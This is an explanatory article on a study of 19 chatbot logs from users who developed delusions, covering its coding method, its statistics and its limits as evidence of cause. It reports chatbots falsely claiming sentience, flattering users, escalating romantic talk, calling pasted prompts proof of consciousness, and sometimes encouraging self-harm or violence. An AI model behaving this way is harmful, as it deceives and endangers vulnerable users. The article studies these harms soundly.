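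The researchers read the logs and developed 28 categories, which a Gemini model then applied to each message. In a test of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters.

| What the researchers counted | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
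| The chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of its messages, in 18 of 19 logs |
| The chatbot gives the user grand significance | 37.5% of its messages |
| The user shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| The user treats the chatbot as sentient | At least once in all 19 logs |

These figures concern mind attribution. None of the 28 categories records whether users attributed intent to the chatbot, so the study cannot show how often they thought it was trying to influence them. The paper is also inconsistent in places. One passage says that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and another says that 15 did.

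After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in return within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated conversations. Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write them.

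The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4 percent of the time, but encouraged or facilitated it 9.9 percent of the time. For 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two different rates at which the chatbots encouraged it, 33 percent and 17 percent. Two researchers checked all the user messages that Gemini placed in these categories. They rejected 51 of the 133 it labelled violent, which suggests that its counts for other rare categories may contain many errors.

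### From a record to a cause

One user in the study by Moore and colleagues believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. The same user expressed love for the chatbot and died by suicide while messaging it. The case shows that a person can be intensely suspicious of a company and still be attached to its product. The log does not establish that the chatbot caused the beliefs or the death. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and the logs they received often did not cover a person's whole history with chatbots.

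A second user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many new conversations. The chatbot called the result "emergent behavior" and told the user that it was evidence of consciousness the user had built. A simpler explanation is that the personality kept returning because the pasted message described how the model should behave. The log therefore shows how the user could repeatedly get apparent confirmation, but not why the user wanted it or found it convincing.

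A third user discussed the hallucinogenic drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses and supposed discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church. Drug use or an existing illness could have contributed to these beliefs, but talking about a drug is not evidence of taking it. The user's earlier state matters most in this case, and the log is weak evidence of it.

Psychiatric records can fill some of this gap. Moore and colleagues cite two studies. Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' notes and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and Pierre and colleagues wrote a case study of one person. Neither study analysed transcripts. Clinicians may know about a patient's earlier illness without knowing what the chatbot said, while researchers who have only the logs may not know about the earlier illness.

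It is impossible to estimate risk from these cases because Moore and colleagues sought people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Chatbots are also so widely used that many users would develop delusions even if chatbots had no effect. If 100 million people used chatbots and one in 5,000 developed delusions each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 20,000 people a year, and some of them would discuss their delusions with a chatbot.

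The study also had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots heavily without coming to harm. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Finding that belief in all 19 logs is therefore less distinctive than it first appears. The chatbots' flattery may also be common in harmless conversations, since the researchers counted even restating what the user had said as sycophancy.

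The order of events can sometimes rule out the possibility that a user held a belief before talking to a chatbot. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. That belief seems to have developed during the conversations, although the person may already have been vulnerable to forming it.
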